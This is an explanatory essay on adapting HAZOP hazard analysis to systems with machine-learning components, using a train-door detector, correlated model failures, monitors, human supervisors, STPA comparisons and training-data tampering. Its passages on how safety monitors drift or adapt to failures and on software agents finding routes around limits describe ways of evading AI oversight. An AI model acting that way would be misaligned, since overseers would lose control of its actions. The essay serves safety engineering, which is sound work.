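Each time the pressure strip touches somebody after the model has reported "clear", the system records a miss. If the model misses an average of 10 people a year, engineers could set an alarm to go off at 16 such contacts in a year. With an unchanged miss rate, that would happen by chance in about one year in 20. If the miss rate doubled, the alarm would go off within the year about 84 per cent of the time. The alarm would help engineers decide when to retrain the model, but it wouldn't protect the person in the doorway, and the count would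 leave out anybody whom both the model and the strip miss.

The monitor can also go out of date. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold during use. It was meant to raise false alarms on about 10 per cent of successful runs, and in most simulated tests the rate stayed between 8 and 9 per cent. When several changes happened at once, the rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent.

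The same work shows how adjustment can go wrong. In one set of tests, the monitor flagged 94 per cent of failing runs when it updated its threshold only after successful runs, but 29 per cent when it updated after every run. In effect, the threshold had adapted to failures. A train operator who lets a monitor adapt to recent service without checking which closings went well runs the same risk.

### People as supervisors

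Many designs rely on a person to catch what the monitors miss. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that frequent prompts cause fatigue, so people ignore them or click them away. This could happen quickly in the door example, where 10,000 false alarms and 10 real ones a year would give a remote operator about 27 alarms a day, with a real one about every five weeks.

Sorting the alarms before people review them can reduce the load. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports on 220 runs of a system of software agents, in which monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules for sorting the findings by type and severity cut the number for human review to 243. Of those, 220 were the same alarm, which went off once in every run, leaving 23 others. The monitors' findings also did not distinguish runs in which the agents made an error on the task from runs in which they did not,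 so reviewers still could not tell which runs had gone wrong.

A human safeguard also needs enough time to act. Kästner suggests that a train should call a remote operator when an obstacle on the track has not moved for twenty seconds. The operator can do this job well because the train is standing still and nothing gets worse while they look. Somebody who has to stop a closing door has only a second or two, and the safety operator in the Tempe crash had no longer than that once the car recognised the danger.

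Molloy and McDermid argue that it is neither reasonable nor ethical to expect drivers to supervise automated lane keeping. They observe that a perception system can be better than a person at some things and much worse at others, so drivers cannot easily predict when it will fail. Trained crews have misread their instruments, as on Air France flight 447 and the warship USS Fitzgerald, and drivers receive far less training. Checks on a driver's attention can also fail. Molloy and McDermid describe a Peugeot that drifted off a motorway while its driver sat in the back seat, having used a water bottle to imitate hands on the wheel.

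They acknowledge that operators can often make up for faulty sensors through training and experience, or by checking the scene themselves. Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they rarely include cases where a supervisor stepped in successfully. The cases show that supervisors can fail but not how often, so an analyst has no failure rate to put in a fault tree. Until the organization running the system measures that rate on its own alarms, a supervisor is better treated as a possible extra benefit than as a safeguard the safety case depends on.

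A supervisor may also lack an independent view. If low sun degrades the model's camera image, a remote operator watching the same camera will struggle too.

### Why independence decides the result

The effect of shared weaknesses is easiest to see with the door's pressure strip. Suppose that 2,000 people a year are standing in the doorway when the door is due to close, and that the model misses 1 in 200 of them, or 10 a year. The strip misses 1 person in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same person is

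P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(strip misses, given that the model has missed).

If the strip detects the people the model misses as reliably as it detects everyone else, the last term is 1 in 1,000, and the door traps one person every 100 years. If the strip misses 1 in 10 of the people the model misses, this small overlap in failures raises the rate a hundredfold, to one person a year.

Nothing about the strip has to be broken for this to happen. The train-door worksheet noted that a strip may not react to thin things such as a dog's lead, and a camera may also have trouble seeing them. Suppose that 1 in 100 people has only a strap or lead between the doors:

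| Who is in the doorway | People a year | Model misses | Strip misses | Trapped a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a strap or lead between the doors | 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 1,980 | None | None | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The bottom row has the same average miss rates as before, so engineers who tested the model and the strip separately would get the same two figures whether the door traps one person a year or one a century. Neither part affects the other, and within the first group they fail independently. The danger comes only from both being more likely to miss the same cases. A second strip of the same kind would help little if it also failed to react to thin things.

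This weakens an apparent advantage of joining a HAZOP to a fault tree, that engineers could test the two parts separately and multiply the results. They also have to test the strip on people the model misses. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they would need 3,000 such people without a failure, which would take 300 years in ordinary service at 10 a year.

A staged test is much faster if engineers know what kind of case the model misses. They can collect recordings of its misses, notice the straps and leads in them, and close a real door on similar items. Thirty closings have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one miss by the strip if it misses 1 in 10. This test needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it suits the black-box approach, but it covers only the kinds of miss that somebody has already noticed.

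### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers have long tried to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by comparing how often such versions failed on the same inputs with how often they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that shared failures were significantly more common than that, and that a few kinds of fault caused most of them. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways.

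Redundancy can still be useful despite that result. The same account adds that Les Hatton later also found that versions did not fail independently, but argued that several versions can be more reliable than one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the comparison for programs written by language models. They used twelve models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three ways of wording the request. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, then chance alone would make them share about

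*F*₁ × *F*₂ ÷ *T*

failures. Two programs that each fail 10 tests out of 100 should share one failure. If they share six, that is more than five standard deviations above what chance predicts.

Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still many more than chance would produce. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 44 per cent of the gain that independent programs would have brought, which implies they would have reached roughly 0.95. With programs from a single model, the share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected programs by hand and found that those failing on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. These were contest problems with precise specifications,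 which leave less room for shared misreadings than most safety requirements do.

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Improving two models may therefore reduce their errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

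A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer, because models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers to those questions.

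Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because models that all answered correctly would then be counted as making the same error. Exam questions are also very different from train doors, so two image detectors might share more or fewer errors than these models do. But the result points in the same direction as Knight and Leveson's experiment forty years earlier, which tested programs written by people.

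*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base model, and test on the same benchmarks. Engineers should measure the overlap, and repeat the measurement after every update. The paper also reports an experiment in which a vote among three programs written by software agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting can therefore remove most failures in some cases, but engineers cannot calculate the reduction for a safety argument by multiplying the error rates.

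How the system combines the votes matters too. If closing the door on somebody is much worse than waiting, one "person" report out of three should be enough to keep it open. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar point using votes from 28 language models. It sets the number of votes needed according to how bad each kind of mistake is and how strongly the errors overlap, and that overlap may differ between good cases and bad ones. Letting any one detector hold the door makes the best use of whatever diversity there is, but it doesn't help a passenger whom all three miss.

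### Checkers that share the doer's mistakes

A doer/checker design fails if the checker tends to accept the doer's errors, which may happen when one model checks another's work.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for differences in how often each model accepts answers and how convincing each wrong answer is.

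Using a different model avoids that problem, but the two models can still share errors. Kim and colleagues had strong models mark other models' answers. The markers scored weaker models too highly because they accepted wrong answers that they had also chosen themselves. The effect was larger when both models came from the same company.

A checker works better when it measures something different from the model, as the gyro sensor on Kästner's train does. The pressure strip responds to contact rather than light, so it is a better check on a camera model than a second camera model would be. The straps example shows that designers must still ask which cases would be difficult for both the model and the checker. That question belongs beside each safeguard in the HAZOP worksheet.

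### Safeguards that need no judgement

Some safeguards work whether or not the model is right. A fence keeps people off the track even when the obstacle detector fails. A limit on the door's closing force makes an impact less harmful, whoever the door hits. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, point out that with safety margins of this sort, engineers do not have to determine in advance exactly how people will use a system. Lifts and aircraft, for example, have enough spare strength to survive loads that nobody predicted. Such margins also mean that engineers do not have to predict which inputs will cause a learned component to make errors.

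Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring only the vehicle's own speed, which a simple sensor can do. A lower speed also makes other safeguards easier to build, because the vehicle can stop in a shorter distance. Ignoring reaction time, a train with a speed of *v* and a braking rate of *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres at 20 metres per second and 12.5 metres at 5 metres per second. The slower train could rely on a short-range sensor that stops it for any solid object ahead. The faster train needs a safeguard that can tell from 200 metres away whether a shape is a person on the track or a bush beside it, which is the judgement the model was built to make.

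Limits restrict the model when it is right as well as when it is wrong. A train that always ran at 5 metres per second would be safe but nearly useless. A limit also blocks only the route where engineers put it, and software agents can find other routes. Some limits also require judgement. Gutfraind and Bier suggest putting several different filters on the inputs and outputs of a language model. A filter that blocks a fixed list of words needs no judgement, but one that blocks harmful advice has to recognise it, and may well be another language model.

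During a HAZOP, the team can sort safeguards by the information each one needs when it acts. The fence needs none, the speed limit needs the speed, and the pressure strip needs to detect whether something is touching the door. Engineers can specify and test all of these without reference to the model, apart from the check for shared difficult cases. A safeguard that has to detect whether something is a pedestrian has the same task as the model, so the team should assume that the two will share errors until somebody has measured how many.

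A train on its own track can rely mostly on the first sort of safeguard, but a car on an ordinary street cannot, because no fence separates it from the people it must avoid, and driving slowly enough to detect them easily would defeat the purpose of driving. Its designers can still limit speed near schools and add radar and lidar, which detect objects differently from a camera. But something still has to recognise that a person is about to step into the road, and a second component that can do that will usually be a learned model too.

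## Which objections to HAZOP does the black-box treatment answer?

The black-box treatment fully answers some of the five objections and leaves others to testing and safeguards, which have their own limits. How much remains unanswered depends mostly on how narrow the model's output is.

### No written intent

The defence takes the model's intent from whatever receives its output, and this works for a detection or a distance. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), needs one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 13.9 metres before it starts to brake and another 13.8 metres (13.9² ÷ 14) while it stops. The braking software therefore needs to know about a pedestrian in the lane at least 28 metres ahead, and a HAZOP team can ask what happens if the report comes later than that. Often, though, nobody has made this calculation.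 Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, look at safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They find that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole vehicle, while proposals for assuring perception look at the component by itself. They offer a template for the missing argument that should connect the two. Habit may explain part of the gap. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), developers have abandoned much of the ordinary work of writing down requirements because they believe machine learning is an entirely new kind of software engineering.

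Agreeing on the format of a message is not enough either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for an interface to specify what each term means, the units and coordinates, how long a report stays valid, how uncertain it is, and what the component reports when it cannot tell. The train door in the worked example fails on the last point, because its model can send only "person", "object" or "clear", even with mud on the lens. A fourth message, "cannot tell", would let the controller hold the door.

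This is harder for broader outputs. Zheng and colleagues note that even "select a safe landing site" has no precise meaning until somebody states the context and the assumptions about the surroundings, and that many open-ended tasks are difficult to specify. A suggested email reply goes to a reader rather than a controller, and the reader's needs change with every email. The defence therefore answers this objection for narrow outputs, as long as someone writes the link from the system's needs to the component's, but it has no general answer for free text.

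### No error rates

Defenders can reply that a HAZOP never needed error rates. Kletz's team discussed a stopped pump without calculating how often pumps stop. But engineers at a chemical plant have seen many pumps stop and can judge from experience which deviations are worth spending money on, whereas nobody has comparable experience with a newly developed model.

The numbers have to come from another activity, and errors can be introduced in the process. For his driverless factory vehicle, Chambers supplements the HAZOP with a *layer of protection analysis*, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. In one row, changes in the surroundings cause a navigation error that would lead to a collision once in ten years without the four safeguards.

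| Safeguard | Chance that it fails when needed | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for abnormal behaviour inside the AI | 1 in 10 | May fail with the navigation model if both learned from similar data |
| Remote operator | 1 in 10 | May be tired or slow |
| Separate lidar system for avoiding collisions | 1 in 100 | Uses a different sensor and design |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 1 in 10 | Does not depend on the AI software |

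Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one collision in a million years. This appears ten times better than Chambers's target of one in 100,000 years, but the calculation leaves out the notes in the last column. If the detector fails whenever the navigation model does, the rate is one in 100,000 years, which is exactly the target. If the person who has to press the stop button is also the remote operator, who misses both chances when inattentive, the rate rises further to one in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target.

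Chambers concludes from the case study that engineers cannot assume their layers of protection are independent. His slides give no source for the figure of once in ten years, on which every later number depends. The black-box treatment relies on testing and a search for shared failures to answer this objection. That is reasonable for a door model that must miss no more than 1 person in 10,000, but it is a poor approach for a system that needs a failure rate too low to demonstrate by testing.

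### Too many inputs

A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than two million digits. But the door controller receives only "person", "object" or "clear". If the truth is also one of these three, the model can be wrong in only six ways, apart from timing errors. Two of the six, "clear" for a person and "clear" for an object, release the door when something is in the way. A team can discuss all six in a morning, because the harm from each error doesn't depend on which image caused it.

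A team that treats the model as a black box loses the causes of its failures, which the original method used to judge safeguards. Had Kletz's team written "no flow, cause unknown", they might have counted the spare pump as a safeguard against an empty store as well as a broken pump. The same mistake is possible with the doorway, where the pressure strip is a good safeguard when low sun blinds the camera but a poor one when only a dog's lead lies between the doors.

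Qi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the developers' side. Their system-level HAZOP of an underwater vehicle lists "misclassification" as a cause, but some of the remedies lie in how developers build and train the model, and the system-level analysis has no node for this work. So they add two levels underneath, one for the development process and one for the model's internals. They call a deviation at those levels a *latent hazard* because it cannot hurt anybody directly. The added levels help to improve the model but do not show which pictures it will get wrong.

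A team can look for triggers without listing individual pictures. Molloy and McDermid describe three sources of uncertainty in a learned model: how well it fits its task, how good its input data are in use, and whether people use it outside its intended scope. The team could turn these into questions beside a dangerous row, asking which ordinary scenes the model might have learned badly, when the camera will deliver a poor picture, and who or what might turn up that the designers did not plan for. For each answer, the team then asks whether the safeguard would fail too.

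For consequences, the black-box treatment fully answers the objection that a model has countless possible inputs, because a few deviations in its output can represent them. Finding the inputs that trigger those deviations is left to testing, but testing alone can't find them because testers also have to decide which cases to stage.

### Retraining

If a new version of the door model sends the same messages to the same controller, every row of the worksheet stays the same. A "clear" message sent while a passenger is in the doorway still closes the door, and the strip is still the safeguard. This is an advantage of working at the interface, because a study of the model's internals would have to start again with each version.

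Retraining the model may invalidate the numbers behind the HAZOP rows. Suppose the old model misses 10 people a year and the door traps somebody once a century. The retrained model misses only 2 people a year, but both have only a strap between the doors, and the strip misses 1 in 10 of those cases, so the door now traps somebody once every five years.

This supports the advice in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems with physical bodies, not to release an update merely because its average benchmark score is better. The framework calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change, followed by targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the system for major ones. These changes include retraining, recalibrated sensors, new kinds of user and changes to a network service.

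*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the previous one. For the door, engineers could replay the same recordings through both models and examine the cases that went from right to wrong. If the new model corrects 40 old misses and adds 10 new ones, total misses fall by 30. Engineers would then try the 10 new misses on a real door to see whether the strip catches them.

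Retraining can also change the interface even if nobody edits a drawing. A larger model may take longer to answer, in which case engineers would need to re-examine the "late" row. The new version may also add a message, such as "wheelchair", that the controller has no rule for. Zheng and colleagues want interface specifications to carry version numbers and to change along with the model, its training data and its conditions of use. They also think engineers need stronger theory before they can re-examine only the part that changed.

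An operator also can't protect the study by refusing to update the model. One of Chambers's worksheets lists periodic software updates as an existing safeguard against drift, and another lists periodic retraining as a control on poor route planning. He adds that both scheduled and triggered reassessments can miss some risks that change over time. The defence answers this objection for the list of deviations, but testers must reassess the error rate and the overlap with the safeguards for each new version.

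### Outputs with no fixed form

For free text, Kästner's breakdown of bad email replies gives a team more to discuss than the guide word "other than" does, and *Planning for Mistakes* points to existing classifications of common mistakes in tasks such as pedestrian detection and reasoning about sentences. These lists cover mistakes people have already seen, so they are a weaker basis for text than for a detector with three possible messages.

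A better reply is to move the node to the point where other software acts on the text, since harm often occurs there and the output may be narrow again. Suppose a shop's chat assistant can issue refunds. Whatever it writes to the customer, the refund command contains an order number, an account and an amount. The team can ask what follows from "more" (too large a refund) or "other than" (the wrong account). The shop can cap the amount, delay payment so that staff can undo it, or have a person approve it. Zheng and colleagues describe the general principle as separating a model's capability from its authority. The model may propose anything, but a separate mechanism decides which proposals take effect.

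This reply fails for two kinds of system. In the first, text can cause harm without any command, as when bad medical advice hurts the person who reads it. In the second, some commands are as open-ended as text, such as one that lets a model write and run its own programs.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety engineers cannot analyse robots that follow free-form instructions from a list of functions, because any sentence may create a new task. It criticises hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list a machine's functions and then the risks of each, and does not mention HAZOP. In its main example, a robot is carrying hot soup when a child playing nearby darts across its path. The robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. An analyst who considers "deliver soup" and "stop for people" separately may find nothing wrong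 with either.

The method identifies the things and activities in an instruction and looks up each one in an expert-written table of physical properties. The table describes a child, for instance, as unpredictable and quick to change direction. A language model then describes how up to three of these properties could combine to cause harm, and a second stage turns the result into a safety requirement. The method produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three people scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. For uncovering rare risks, they gave this method an average of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.4 for the same language model without the table.

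This is evidence that the table helps a language model, but hardly evidence that lists of functions fail, since Chen and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of prompting a model and not with a team of engineers. The scores also measure how good the scenarios seemed to reviewers, not whether such accidents happen. The table is itself a fixed list, but it lists properties instead of functions, which makes it far easier to reuse. A program can also work through more combinations than a team could, such as the 161,700 groups of three that 100 factors make. Chen and colleagues present the method as an assistant to experts, and a HAZOP team could use it that way to find scenarios.

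A black-box HAZOP can find some hazards by studying the robot's movement commands, because a robot that accepts any instruction still has a top speed and a limited force. But how hard the robot may brake depends on what it is carrying, and braking gently to avoid spilling the soup conflicts with stopping quickly for the child. A low speed limit would allow both, since a robot moving at half a metre per second and braking at a gentle 1 metre per second squared stops within 13 centimetres, but the team would have to think of the soup to know that the limit was needed.

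The black-box treatment answers the objection well for models whose text affects the system only through a narrow command, but not where the text itself does the harm or where anyone can set the task.

### Khlaaf's critique

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) makes a broader criticism of the safety methods that AI developers have borrowed from other industries, arguing that failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees do not suit AI. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2026.

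Her reasoning starts with hardware. Electronic parts fail at random, for example because of radiation, and engineers can measure the average time between failures. Software fails systematically. If two threads wrongly use the same variable, the program will fail whenever conditions trigger the mistake, and only a design change removes it. A method that assumes random failures therefore does little to uncover design faults, and a method that examines parts one at a time misses failures that emerge from the whole system. Learned models add to the problem because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

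Khlaaf names FMEA and fault trees but mentions HAZOP only through a reference to CV-HAZOP, an adaptation for checking the test data of computer vision systems. She counts CV-HAZOP among the few attempts to bring in the more general techniques she prefers. FMEA starts from component failures, whereas Gutfraind and Bier define HAZOP as an examination of a process or operation. A HAZOP team that asks "what if this value is wrong?" makes no assumption about whether a worn part or a design mistake caused the error.

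One of Khlaaf's own examples illustrates the difference. Because of a systematic software fault, a calculation in a self-driving car's planning software yields "not a number", a computer's marker for an invalid result, instead of the speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. A HAZOP team could catch this by applying the guide word "other than" to the speed-limit flow and asking what the receiving software does with a value that is not a speed. Engineers can then make the software reject such values without knowing how the fault arose.

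Another of her examples is harder for the method. A skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of non-white patients is more likely to miss their cancers. "No detection" puts a missed cancer on the worksheet, but the row is the same for every patient, so it doesn't prompt the team to ask whose cancers the classifier misses. The guidewords can therefore uncover a systematic fault that shows in the form of the output, but they are much weaker when the fault lies in which cases the classifier gets wrong.

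In practice, a HAZOP can also come to resemble the methods that Khlaaf criticises, a complaint Hawkins made about the lane-centring study. *Planning for Mistakes* also describes HAZOP as working forward from component mistakes, with FMEA to trace their effects.

The critique applies most strongly to another part of the defence, the step that enters "the model is wrong" in a fault tree. The defenders have already conceded the main fact, since Kästner's detector that always misses wheelchair users has the kind of systematic fault that Khlaaf describes. He can accept her premise and keep the tree because he uses it to see which events must occur together, not to multiply probabilities.

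Even a fault tree without numbers needs its events to be independent, however, and a strap that both the camera and the pressure strip miss triggers two events at once. Analysts can correct the tree by adding the strap as its own event, but only after somebody has thought of it. To that extent, Khlaaf's objection to the tree holds even for Kästner's cautious version.

Her alternative doesn't supply the rates either. She recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, which ranks each hazard by its severity and probability. In one illustration, she rates harm from a language model's biased text as "occasional", which means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. But she also says that engineers cannot quantify the novel failures of AI systems the way they quantify failures of control equipment, and she treats estimating likelihoods as outside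 the paper's scope.

Her other main proposal suits the defence better. She wants every assessment to state an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the designers mean the system to work. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against set requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. She thinks general-purpose models likewise need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A black-box HAZOP of a train door meets her requirement from the start, because the team needs a scenario and a receiver before it can write a row. The team would have neither for a language model with no stated use.

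## Which hazards does the black-box treatment leave unexamined?

A black-box HAZOP can miss four kinds of hazard. The team looks for departures from an intent, so it can miss harm that occurs even when every output is correct. It works at the model's interfaces and does not look for causes of error in the training data. Because it takes one deviation at a time, it can overlook damage that builds up over many outputs, each acceptable on its own. It also follows the flows in a diagram, so it can miss messages that an AI agent, meaning a model that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions, sends along a route the diagram does not show.

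### When every output is right

The train-door worksheet has no row for hazards that arise when the model's message is correct and on time, because each row starts from a message that is wrong, missing or late. For example, a mother might board the driverless train while her four-year-old son stays on the platform. The doorway is empty, so the model correctly outputs "clear". The door closes on time without touching anyone, and the train leaves with the boy alone at the platform edge.

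*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) sorts the dangerous outputs of learned components by whether the output was accurate and whether the developers had expected it. In two of the four categories, the output is accurate. For example, a lane-keeping system whose training data left out roadworks may correctly measure its distance to an old line that road workers have removed or replaced. The car then follows a lane that no longer exists and may enter the next lane.

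Their other example is an unmanned aircraft that has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions. Banking left often works, and the training rewards it. But when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the unmanned aircraft banks left while the other pilot follows the rules, the two aircraft turn towards the same side.

How much of this a HAZOP can find depends on how the team words the intent. If the lane-keeping model only has to measure the distance to a line, measuring the distance to an old line is not a deviation. If it has to give the steering the lane's position, using the old line is an obvious case of "other than". Taking the intent from the receiver, as the defence recommends, helps with the lane. It helps less with the aircraft, because the flight controls need only a valid bank angle, and a left bank is valid. The danger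 comes from what a second pilot will do, and the diagram doesn't include that pilot.

A team could count any harm as a deviation by writing the intent as "nobody gets hurt", but it could not usefully apply guidewords to an intent that broad.

### How STPA looks for these hazards

STPA, the method that Hong and colleagues adapted for their hiking assistant, starts from the harm. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, describe its four steps, which would run as follows for the train door:

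1. The analysts decide which losses matter and which states of the system could lead to them. One loss is an injured child, and one hazardous state is a small child alone beside a departing train.
2. They draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers, with commands running down and feedback running up. The remote operator is above the door controller, which is above the door.
3. They take each command and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe.
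4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely in those circumstances.

The third step uses four fixed categories. For the command "close the door", they could give these results:

| Category | Example on the train |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The station fills with smoke and the train cannot leave because the door is open |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The door closes between a mother and her son |
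| Too early, too late or out of order | The door closes before the warning tone, and boarding passengers stumble |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The door keeps pushing after it has touched somebody |

The case of the mother and son belongs in the second row. In the fourth step, the analysts would notice that the only information the door controller has about the platform is whether the doorway is clear. They might then ask for a handle inside the train that holds it at the platform, or a way for the mother to call the operator. The model made no mistake, and neither remedy would change it.

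An analyst could not find the hazard to the mother and son from the categories alone, however, without knowing that train doors can separate families. STPA also requires analysts to ask when a correct command would be dangerous and to record the circumstances. Heikkilä and colleagues note that every STPA scenario includes its context, which HAZOP does not emphasize in the same way.

STPA also treats people as controllers. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the problems analysts commonly look for with human operators: missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. For reasons like these, the paper reports, engineers often regard STPA as covering everything that older reliability-based methods would find, and more.

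### Three AI systems under STPA

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried the method on three AI systems that differ in their models and in how people use them. One predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies in the Netherlands so that doctors can test for it early. Another, under development in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without human involvement. The third case is image generators that artists use to plan videos.

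The researchers listed 14 losses across the three systems. Only two, death or injury to a baby or a patient, were traditional concerns of a safety study. Seven concerned performance, such as wasted time or money, and five were social, such as harm to a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity. The researchers then drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, covering data preparation, model development and model use.

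One unsafe action was that the people who prepare the sepsis data might choose a clinical variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, although the system is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect it. A model trained this way could look accurate in tests but alert doctors only to cases they already suspected. Another finding was that if a hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, the system controls the doctor rather than the reverse, which changes the order of the diagram.

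A HAZOP team might have found the late sepsis warning if it had defined the intent as meeting the doctors' need. It would have been less likely to find the change in authority, because the same alarm travels along the same line before and after the change.

This is good evidence that STPA works on AI systems with little alteration and draws attention to people and organisations. Rismani and colleagues applied no second method to the same systems, so they provide no evidence that STPA finds more than a HAZOP. The lead author carried out the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and the team checked them with experts and against the literature. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, that STPA takes time and expertise, and that a diagram of commands and feedback captures collaboration between people poorly.

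### What happens when analysts try both methods

Heikkilä and colleagues came closer to a fair test of STPA against HAZOP. They studied a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams agreed on the system's boundaries and level of detail, and spent a similar amount of time.

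HAZOP and STPA produced mostly similar scenarios. Many hazards of the driverless fleet came from commands that arrived late or in the wrong order, which both methods are good at identifying. The methods differed as their underlying theories would predict. HAZOP gave no help with faults in the intended function itself, and its users could overlook whether a vehicle had carried out a command. STPA took more effort to learn, and its long written results made the most important problems hard to see quickly.

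Heikkilä and colleagues report no scenario counts because they planned from the start to judge the methods by the participants' experience. The teams exchanged some ideas at the beginning, which may explain part of the agreement. Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that STPA complements HAZOP and might replace it, but that nobody can yet say which.

Other comparisons also leave the question open. Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019), in *Hazard Analysis*, studied the transfer of liquefied natural gas between ships and also found the two methods complementary, but warned that they had studied only one case. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods for automatic emergency braking. They used a model that predicts whether people will accept and use a technology, not how many hazards each method finds.

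Published comparisons of how many hazards each method finds on the same system are hard to find, and such counts would be hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues' 1,159 hazards became 50 after merging, and either number would accurately describe the same work. A better measure would be how many of the system's later accidents each team had listed among its hazards.

According to Heikkilä and colleagues, the STPA handbook makes the stronger claim that in every evaluation, STPA has found all the scenarios that HAZOP and other traditional methods found, plus many more. They point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this.

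The evidence supports adding an STPA where a correct output could do harm, but it does not show that a team should give up HAZOP. Adding a guideword to HAZOP would take less work, and the standard allows this before the study begins. A team could add "as intended" and ask, for each output, who might get hurt if it is correct. The worksheet could then include the mother and son, but only if the team has chosen to discuss their scenario.

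### Causes that precede deployment

A team that treats the model as a black box records "the model is wrong" without asking how it became wrong, so the worksheet omits bad labels, missing data and deliberate tampering. HILLS, a three-level method that Qi and colleagues tried on an underwater vehicle, also applies guidewords to the levels below the system to try to capture these causes.

Some of the old guidewords needed new meanings. In a plant, "less" can mean too little liquid, and at the development level it means too little data. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added five words:

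- "Wrong" covers a wrong setting or data value.
- "Invalid" covers data that may conflict with other components.
- "Incomplete" covers partial data values.
- "Incapable" covers data that people cannot label.
- "Perturbed" covers data that an outside attacker has altered.

The table shows examples of what each level produced.

| Level | Deviation | Possible cause | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
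| System | No action, so the vehicle drifts off its path | The camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Wrong label, so accuracy is low | A person makes a mistake | Checks on the labels |
| Development | Attack on data collection | Somebody contaminates the data | Checks on where the data came from |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of features, so the output is wrong | Unsuitable settings | Explanation tools that locate the faulty layer |

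The development level adds the most to a black-box study, because labelling mistakes and contaminated data have identifiable causes and an organisation can make someone responsible for preventing them. The innermost level adds less. Some of its remedies, such as using more layers or a better learning rate, are ordinary advice for training a model, and the team can't use any of them to predict which objects the vehicle will fail to recognise.

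Qi and colleagues assume that remedies are easier to apply at the higher levels. Analysts can therefore stop before the innermost level once they have found and dealt with all the hazards at the other levels. This saves work, but no team can know that it has found all the hazards. The rule is risky for sabotage, though it is reasonable for accidental errors, where a good safeguard outside the model works whatever went wrong in training.

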